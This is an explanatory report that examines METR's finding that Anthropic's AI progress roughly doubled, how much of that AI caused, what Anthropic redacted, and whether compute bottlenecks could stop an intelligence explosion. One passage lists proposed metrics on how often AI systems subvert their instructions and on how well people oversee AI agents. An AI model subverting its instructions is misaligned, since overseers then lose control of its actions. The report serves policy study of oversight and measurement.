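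About half of the progress in these models would therefore have happened without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. That similarity partly answers Ord's objection to OpenAI's curve, which was that recent models may do better on code only because companies train them on more of it.

Nineteen models is a small sample, and several came from the same developers. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer and probably distillation from closed models. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to distil from, so its models might improve more slowly at a fixed loss, but they might also improve faster because it can spend more on later training. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies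 to the leading closed models. OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that the share for such models can be much higher than half for long periods.

Even so, 6.9 points a year is a rough estimate of the error from ignoring improvements in later training. A lab that perfectly predicted its model's loss a year ahead, but assumed that later training would not improve, would underestimate the model's score by about 7 points, which is close to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 on the same index.

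### How far ahead a lab can see

In December 2026 Anthropic had evidence about two generations of models beyond the one its customers were using. It had trained and tested the first, the unreleased November model, but had not begun pretraining the second because Dario Amodei had just postponed the run by at least six weeks, to January. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. With further training and testing after that, the second model was very unlikely to be released before mid-2027. Still, Anthropic's small-scale experiments should have given it a good estimate of that model's loss.

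A lab can therefore predict loss half a year or a little more ahead, but it can't predict abilities as far ahead. Once pretraining ends, it can apply its current reinforcement learning to the new model and measure the result, which gives it a reasonable minimum for the finished model's abilities. It cannot measure improvements in later training that its researchers have not made yet. Two Anthropic models with nearly equal losses show how much these improvements can matter. The unreleased August model, with a loss of 0.238, scored 175.8 on the AECI, and Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, scored 179.4.

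New pretraining methods also limit the forecast, because a scaling law describes one recipe and cannot predict a jump like the one at Mythos. Some methods would also make the loss a less meaningful measure. Kaplan's examples include extra training objectives and text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. Such changes can make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never used the letter Z, which would have a terrible perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

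Even a correct forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI could have predicted from small runs roughly when it would reach that loss. But according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nor does anyone know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Forecasters who agree on when OpenAI will reach that range can still disagree about whether a model at that level could run a research programme.

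Benchmarks should help connect loss with ability, but the best models now score near the maximum on many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On the S-shaped curve that the capabilities index uses, an improvement that would raise a score from 50 to 67 percent would raise a score of 98 only to 99. A lab could therefore predict the next model's score on such a test almost perfectly and still learn next to nothing about the model. The lab needs harder tests, but it can't extrapolate a trend on them until some model has partly succeeded.

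Companies could show how well they forecast by giving an outside evaluator their predicted loss and index score before each large run. The evaluator would publish the predictions beside the results once the model was finished. An error in the predicted loss would reveal a weakness in the scaling law. If the predicted loss was right but the index score was wrong, the company had misjudged what later training would add. OpenAI's GPT-4 report provided one such comparison for loss in 2023, but a single success with a recipe now several generations old is limited evidence of how well companies forecast.

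## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Training experiments can show that a new recipe is better than an old one, but not whether AI helped researchers find it sooner. AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be without AI's help. Nobody can observe the speed without AI, because the leading companies all use AI in their research. Anyone estimating the acceleration has to work out how much faster progress has become and then how much of the increase AI caused.

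METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. METR is much more certain of the first finding than the second, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence for either.

### What METR's staff could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it received measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building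 AI* (2026) that the team also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them, so it learned about them from the company's records and staff. The date each model became available to most employees, which was in those records, was especially useful because it let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

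### How much faster progress became

To measure the pace of progress, METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, rose before and after October 2025. According to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

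| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | As low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times |

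The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes mostly from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. That assumption matters more when the best models are close to full marks, because it affects how much the last few points add to the index. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only 10 percent.

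The result also depends on what counts as normal progress. The recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. Anthropic estimates the earlier pace at 13.6, which would make the ratio 2.1. If 20 points were a normal year, the ratio would be only 1.45. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been in a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

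METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including those models would make the measurement less accurate. The first explanation favours a figure near 1.4, and the second favours one near 1.9.

METR based its overall judgement of about 2 on both the index and internal evidence that it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement, and it applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade.

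### What the unreleased models added

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration if few models come after it. Suppose a company normally gains 14 index points a year. One year, a new method adds 10 points at once, but progress otherwise continues at the old pace. The company gains 24 points that year, or 1.7 times the usual amount. Only later models can show whether the pace has changed. In the six months after the jump, the company should gain 7 more points at the old pace, or 14 if its pace has doubled.

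The results from Anthropic's public models could be explained by a jump at Mythos. Its unreleased models supplied later data points before enough were publicly available. Mowshowitz notes that adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The private scores were therefore more useful for showing the shape of the trend than for changing the acceleration estimate.

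The shape of the trend on METR's chart is not completely settled. dprkay redrew the chart without its trend lines and with different selections of models, arguing that the original framed sparse data too strongly. Mythos also replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, so part of the rise may be a one-time gain from model size.

In December, Kaplan published scores for unreleased models that extend the series past the end of METR's access. The scores rose at a rate of about 42 points a year from August to November, and about 27 from September to November. Three models over three months cannot establish a trend, and the gap between the two rates shows how noisy such short comparisons are. But even the lower rate is about twice Anthropic's old estimate of 13.6 points a year, which is hard to reconcile with a single jump in the spring.

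### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by treating the doubling as the product of two factors:

2 = 2<sup>0.8</sup> × 2<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

On this reading, other changes at Anthropic alone would have made progress 1.15 times as fast, and AI multiplied that pace by 1.74.

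The 80 percent could instead refer to the extra progress. If Anthropic now makes two years of old-style progress in a year, one of those years is extra, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI the company would have made 1.2 years of progress, so AI made it 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. The choice of method hardly matters. The inputs matter much more, as the first method shows:

| Overall acceleration | If AI caused 50% | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
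|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

METR either calculated each overall figure in the table or would not find it surprising. AI may therefore have made Anthropic's progress anywhere from slightly faster to more than twice as fast. The estimate of 1.7 is a reasonable central guess, but forecasters who treat it as a measurement ignore most of that range.

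### Whether AI was the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation, since companies have usually improved models by training them with more compute. But it does not answer Tadepalli's objection that researchers also use compute for experiments, so a company could speed up their work by giving them more of it, without larger training runs.

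Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Readers cannot evaluate that change because Anthropic redacted the reasoning for it.

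The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation based on public scores. OpenAI's pace of progress on the ordinary capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace did not increase in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. The two speedups look much alike, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original pace, which they might be if a second, AI-driven doubling had followed the first.

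This explanation gives a serious reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration, but not that the acceleration happened. It fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It is also partly compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can gain from a new way of using compute without increasing the total any faster. However, METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for it, which nostalgebraist did not, and still judged that AI was the main cause a year later. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a better training method caused the doubling, progress should stay on its new straight line or slow down as the method matures, whereas if AI caused it, the pace should change as the AI gets better.

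AI did not need to work alone to speed up AI research. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. METR also saw no bottleneck holding back progress, but that does not settle whether the acceleration will compound.

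### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had removed. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material, which a table in the assessment describes in general terms, includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

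The public can therefore examine the evidence on the index fairly well, but it has much less evidence on AI's role and possible bottlenecks, which matter most for predicting the future. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs move faster. There is also a safety argument, because publishing a list of which research methods worked could speed up the process METR was investigating. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but it does not explain why a second evaluator could not read them in confidence.

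Anthropic also narrowed the investigation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions, which gives an evaluator that depends on invitations a reason to be gentle. METR was openly critical here, but readers can't know what another evaluator would have written.

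### The August risk report, in public and in private

METR's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a company can leave out without stating anything false.

In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it estimated a factor just below 2 and thought the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

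The public version did contain warnings. Anthropic said that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products (Benzinga, 2026). It also said it was less sure than before that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

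The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter if Anthropic had not made 2 a threshold. Under the company's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

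Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR is more cautious, saying it is plausible that the models that existed on 15 July had crossed it. METR also agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The policy can be read in two ways. If AI must account for the whole doubling, METR's central figures fall short, since they imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling from all sources, the figures meet the condition. Companies and outsiders could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, which is a weakness in a threshold meant to trigger safety measures. Defining the measurement and the baseline in advance would help.

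Anthropic had not redacted anything in its February risk report that it asked METR to comment on, but METR said the report's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. It reviewed the published argument and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic's private report described something close to that.

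### Why researchers misjudge their own speed-up

Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them can be badly wrong, as METR's experiments with software developers show. This limits what a company can learn from staff surveys, even though they seem to be a simpler way to measure acceleration.

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

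The tools of early 2025 are long obsolete, so the slowdown is not evidence about today's AI, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still instructive. They believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in April, their reported productivity gain of 4 times would have been about 2.7 times.

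Repeating the trial became difficult as the tools improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced newer data, but the resulting speedup estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low because developers who expected a large benefit tended not to take part. Such a trial can measure the effect only on the people and tasks that remain in it. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and has no effect on the other half. If the developer leaves out the first half because they refuse to do those tasks without AI, the trial will find no benefit.

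The surveys and the trials are therefore biased in opposite directions, and the true effect of AI probably lies between their estimates. For Anthropic's staff in spring 2026, that range is still wide, from a factor of about 1.2 to 4.

Survey questions are also ambiguous. An engineer who reports a fourfold gain may only mean that they write code four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition. If AI quadrupled the value of the technical staff's labour, Anthropic would be equally happy for them to have no AI but do all their work four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood thought a gain this large very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if convinced of it.

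### Counting code instead

Anthropic also has a more objective measure, the amount of code its contributors add per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless argues that coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

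The gain from extra code depends on how coding combines with other research work. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, as in a square-root formula like Cotra's, eight times the code with no change in other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code counts for only a third, output doubles. If half of the new code is padding, these multiples fall to 2 and about 1.6. Since AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and code is easier to produce than to use well, the argument depends mostly on Kwa's assumption about quality.

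Progress on a single task is even less reliable as a guide to research as a whole. On one of Anthropic's recurring tests, in which a model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported these figures and noted that nobody outside the company had audited them. Even if they are exactly right, they cover only code optimisation, which is one part of building a model. The other parts did not speed up as much, and METR's estimate for the company as a whole was a doubling.

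### What a twelvefold speed-up would mean

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

It is compatible with METR's much smaller estimate, because labour is only one input to research and algorithms are only one source of progress. Cotra's model gives a rough conversion, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress:

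| True gain in labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times, as staff reported | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| 8 times, if they overestimated by a factor of 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| 4.8 times, if they overestimated by a factor of 2.5 | 2.2 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times |

The factor of 1.5 is the developers' error in METR's trial, and the factor of 2.5 is the gap between Anthropic's April survey and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6. The square root in the model shrinks these errors, so even a poor estimate of labour productivity can give a useful estimate of overall progress. METR's central figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which matches the last row best.

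This is still weak support. The model assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and it leaves out Cotra's point that the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the figures in the last column are probably too high. It also cannot correct for an error that grows over time. If staff exaggerated by a factor of 1.5 in April and 5 in October, a real gain of 2.4 in October would look like 12.

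### Figures that would settle the question

Better evidence would combine measurements of what goes into research with measurements of what comes out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers. Alan Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI. Several of the fourteen concern human oversight of AI, such as what permissions AI systems have and how often they subvert their instructions. These six are more relevant to acceleration:

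| GovAI metric | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | The effect of AI on particular research tasks |
| Staff surveys | Changes in perceived productivity, if the questions stay the same |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks AI has taken over and which still need people |
| Number of researchers | How much extra labour came from hiring |
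| Distribution of compute | How much extra compute went to experiments |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether the company is replacing labour with computing |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute and capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Outsiders can start to estimate headcount and compute from public sources. No single metric is enough to measure acceleration, so Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the metrics together.

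Suppose a company's algorithms are improving 3 times as fast as before. In Cotra's model, labour and experiment compute must together have increased by a factor of 9 (3²). If hiring and experiment compute grew at their normal rates, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by 9. But if the company had 1.5 times as many researchers and twice as much experiment compute as normal growth would have given it, those changes account for a factor of 3, and AI only needs to account for the remaining factor of 3. Algorithms improve equally fast in both cases, but the company's researcher headcount and experiment compute are enough to tell them apart.

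Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the proposal on 17 September, about halfway through METR's investigation.

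AI's share of research is the most direct measure, but it does not translate easily into a speed-up. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research work. If the people leading the other 74 percent had worked no faster than before, total output would have been about 1.35 times (1 / 0.74) what they could do alone. A larger speed-up would require AI to have made people much more productive in the work they still led. The researcher who used to skip experiments is an example, but one anecdote cannot show how common such gains were.

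The figures on compute allocation could help separate AI's contribution from that of extra experiments, but METR did not verify them because Anthropic withdrew that part of the investigation.

The most valuable addition would be a consistently measured record of the compute multiplier Anthropic's researchers found in each quarter since 2023. Together with headcount and experiment compute, this record of algorithmic progress would let outsiders repeat the calculation above with real numbers. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, but it could publish the record as an index, with the first quarter set to 100, without revealing the methods behind it. Competitors would learn how fast Anthropic was moving, but METR has already published an estimate of that.

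Even these figures would leave some uncertainty about the cause. A company could reduce it by giving some randomly chosen research teams access to a new internal model several weeks before the others, then comparing what the teams achieve. The result would be rough, because a few weeks is short for research and teams share ideas. But nobody would have to give up AI altogether, the requirement that spoiled METR's later trial with developers.

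### Access by invitation or by subpoena

Independent evaluators also need to be able to check the figures. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such arrangements across the industry in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. A second organisation with the same documents could show whether METR's figure of 80 percent reflects the evidence or the judgement of one small team, which matters because METR's own staff disagreed about the results.

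Voluntary access depends on the company's continuing consent. Anthropic invited METR, dropped one check and decided what the public could read. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments create systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They think suitable metrics include compute distribution and capital share. Regular reports would let officials track changes over time without giving competitors the details, though industry totals would hide an acceleration at a single company.

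The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees and wants lawmakers to see whatever the company and Amodei know about the subject, as well as METR's full report. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, so the company could not simply decline or withdraw part of the investigation. Congress could also keep sensitive material confidential, which would answer much of McCandlish's objection.

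A subpoena would produce only the records that exist when Congress asks, while the pace of research may change within months. Lawmakers would need technical help to interpret evidence that divided both METR's team and Anthropic's researchers, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely. A company that expects a subpoena might also write down less. These problems are reasons to combine a subpoena with regular reporting, but Congress could still ask for the material that METR has identified and Anthropic has collected.

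Congress could request the same records from OpenAI. If nostalgebraist is right, the records of OpenAI's doubling in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025 should both show that the gains came from reinforcement learning, with little change in how much each researcher got done. If METR is right, Anthropic's records for 2026 should differ from both.

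## Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

AI could double the pace of AI research without increasing it further. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even when a company runs short of things that AI cannot easily supply, such as chips.

Cotra explains that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace, because the easy ideas run out sooner while a company's human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with a pace that keeps rising, levels off, or falls back.

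### Three steps in the loop

Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's study. One is that AI will soon automate AI research completely. The other is that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He updated strongly towards the first, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards the second, which depends on whether AI can keep improving AI with a fixed amount of compute. He breaks that loop into three steps:

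| Step | Davidson's view after METR's study | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better models give more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought | A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour |
| More labour gives more total research effort | Stronger, but compute bottlenecks are still plausible | Progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute |
| More effort gives better models | A little stronger | Some recent progress came easily, for example from reinforcement learning |

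The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its three steps. With invented strengths of 2, 0.8 and 0.5, the loop has a strength of 0.8. One point of improvement in a model then leads to another 0.8 points, which lead to another 0.64, and so on, until progress from this source stops at a total gain of 5 points. If the loop's strength were above 1, each point would lead to more than one further point, and the gains would keep growing. Raising the first step from 2 to 3 would bring the loop to 1.2, enough for an explosion. But if a shortage of compute then cut the second step from 0.8 to 0.3, the loop would fall to 0.45. Evidence that one step has become stronger therefore may not settle whether an explosion will happen.

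Davidson also argues that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up have to explain it some other way. If AI added less labour than METR thinks, Anthropic got more progress from each unit of effort, which strengthens the third step. The same reasoning applies to nostalgebraist's suggestion that reinforcement learning caused the doubling. But a productive new method may raise the return on effort for only a year or two, and an explosion would need high returns to last.

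Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, mainly because of the second step. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model of his in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but Davidson gets that result by assuming that better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Even without that assumption, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

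### How a shortage of compute could cap the gain

If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments, the extra labour could go into choosing and designing experiments better, or it could sit idle waiting for chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either eventually limits research progress.

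A standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs is

research output = (½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

and ε is the elasticity. When ε is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute, as in Cotra's model. When ε is 0.5, it becomes 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour). The table sets compute at 1 and increases only labour.

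| Research labour | Output if ε = 0.5 | Output if ε = 1 | Output if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never reaches 2, however much labour the company adds. But doubling labour gives almost the same result in every column. The difference between 1.33 and 1.41 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates, so a modest speed-up hardly helps to distinguish a feedback loop that is about to stall from one that could continue for years.

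The columns differ clearly at a tenfold rise in labour, but nobody knows how much labour has risen, so output alone can't identify the elasticity. If a lab's research output has risen 1.7 times with compute unchanged, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that labour rose 5.7 times, and an elasticity of 1 implies 2.9 times. Estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' labour vary by more than the gap between these figures, so either elasticity could be right.

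A large enough speed-up can still rule out the tightest bottlenecks. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and compute has stayed on its old trend, the case in the first column is impossible. On this basis, Davidson says that METR's finding rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen some economists endorse. But the ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight were one-third instead of one-half, the ceiling with an elasticity of 0.5 would be 3, which is consistent with a 2.5-fold speed-up. Davidson always thought a somewhat later bottleneck was the most plausible kind, and a speed-up of two or three times cannot rule that out.

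Chips also run the AI systems that do research, so a company with a fixed supply has to choose between more AI workers and more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, along with experiment compute, training compute, data and the human labour needed for tasks that AI cannot do. Any of these could weaken the link between better AI and faster algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the human labour. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. But the model leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute by design, so it can't show whether they would stop an intelligence explosion.

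### What the elasticity means for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software could improve explosively with the number of chips fixed. They assume that an AI can already do everything a human AI researcher does, and that

rate of improvement = constant × A<sup>φ</sup> × (research effort)<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of the algorithms. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder to find, and if it is above 1, each gets easier. λ is at most 1 and allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Research effort combines labour and compute, with γ as the weight on compute. Growth is explosive under these conditions:

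| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so yes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.8, so no |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so no |

The values in the last column are invented, but they show that two people could agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find and still disagree about whether an explosion would happen, only because they assume different elasticities. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible. If φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

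A large burst of progress is possible even with a lower elasticity. The conditions concern growth without limit, and a company could still improve its algorithms many times over before scarce compute slowed it. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly argued that how long software-driven acceleration lasts depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other. It knew of no good estimate and suggested looking at the rest of the economy, where inputs often complement each other. The rest of the economy is a weak guide to AI research, however, because the labour in AI research can redesign the experiments.

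### Estimating it from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two for the research it wanted, and measured how strongly the mix responded to the change in relative price.

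The first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, well above 1. At that elasticity, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much.

The second estimate uses the same data but counts experiments instead of chips. As the best models grow, a company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used for training to get the number of experiments the company could afford at close to the size of the leading models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more labour would add nothing without more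 large experiments.

The data are weak for both estimates, and especially for the second. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run stays constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. They also estimated many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

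Later evidence makes the fixed ratio look doubtful. Drawing on share-sale documents from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Companies also use chips to test ideas, generate synthetic data and train models they never release, so developing a model costs much more than its final run.

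The companies' records of research compute, wages and headcount would supply the missing numbers and correct the worst errors, but they would not show which of the two estimates to believe. That depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a number for how small an experiment can be, relative to a company's largest model, and still allow reliable extrapolation. If a thousandth of the size is enough, the company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. They treat this number as fixed, but if AI researchers could work reliably with experiments ten times smaller, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments, and the shortage of large experiments would matter much less.

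### Whether extra compute drove the acceleration

Davidson's view of the second step assumes that labour accelerated at Anthropic while compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and a company whose researchers suddenly got more done would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI.

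Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops the argument with a formula from the same model:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

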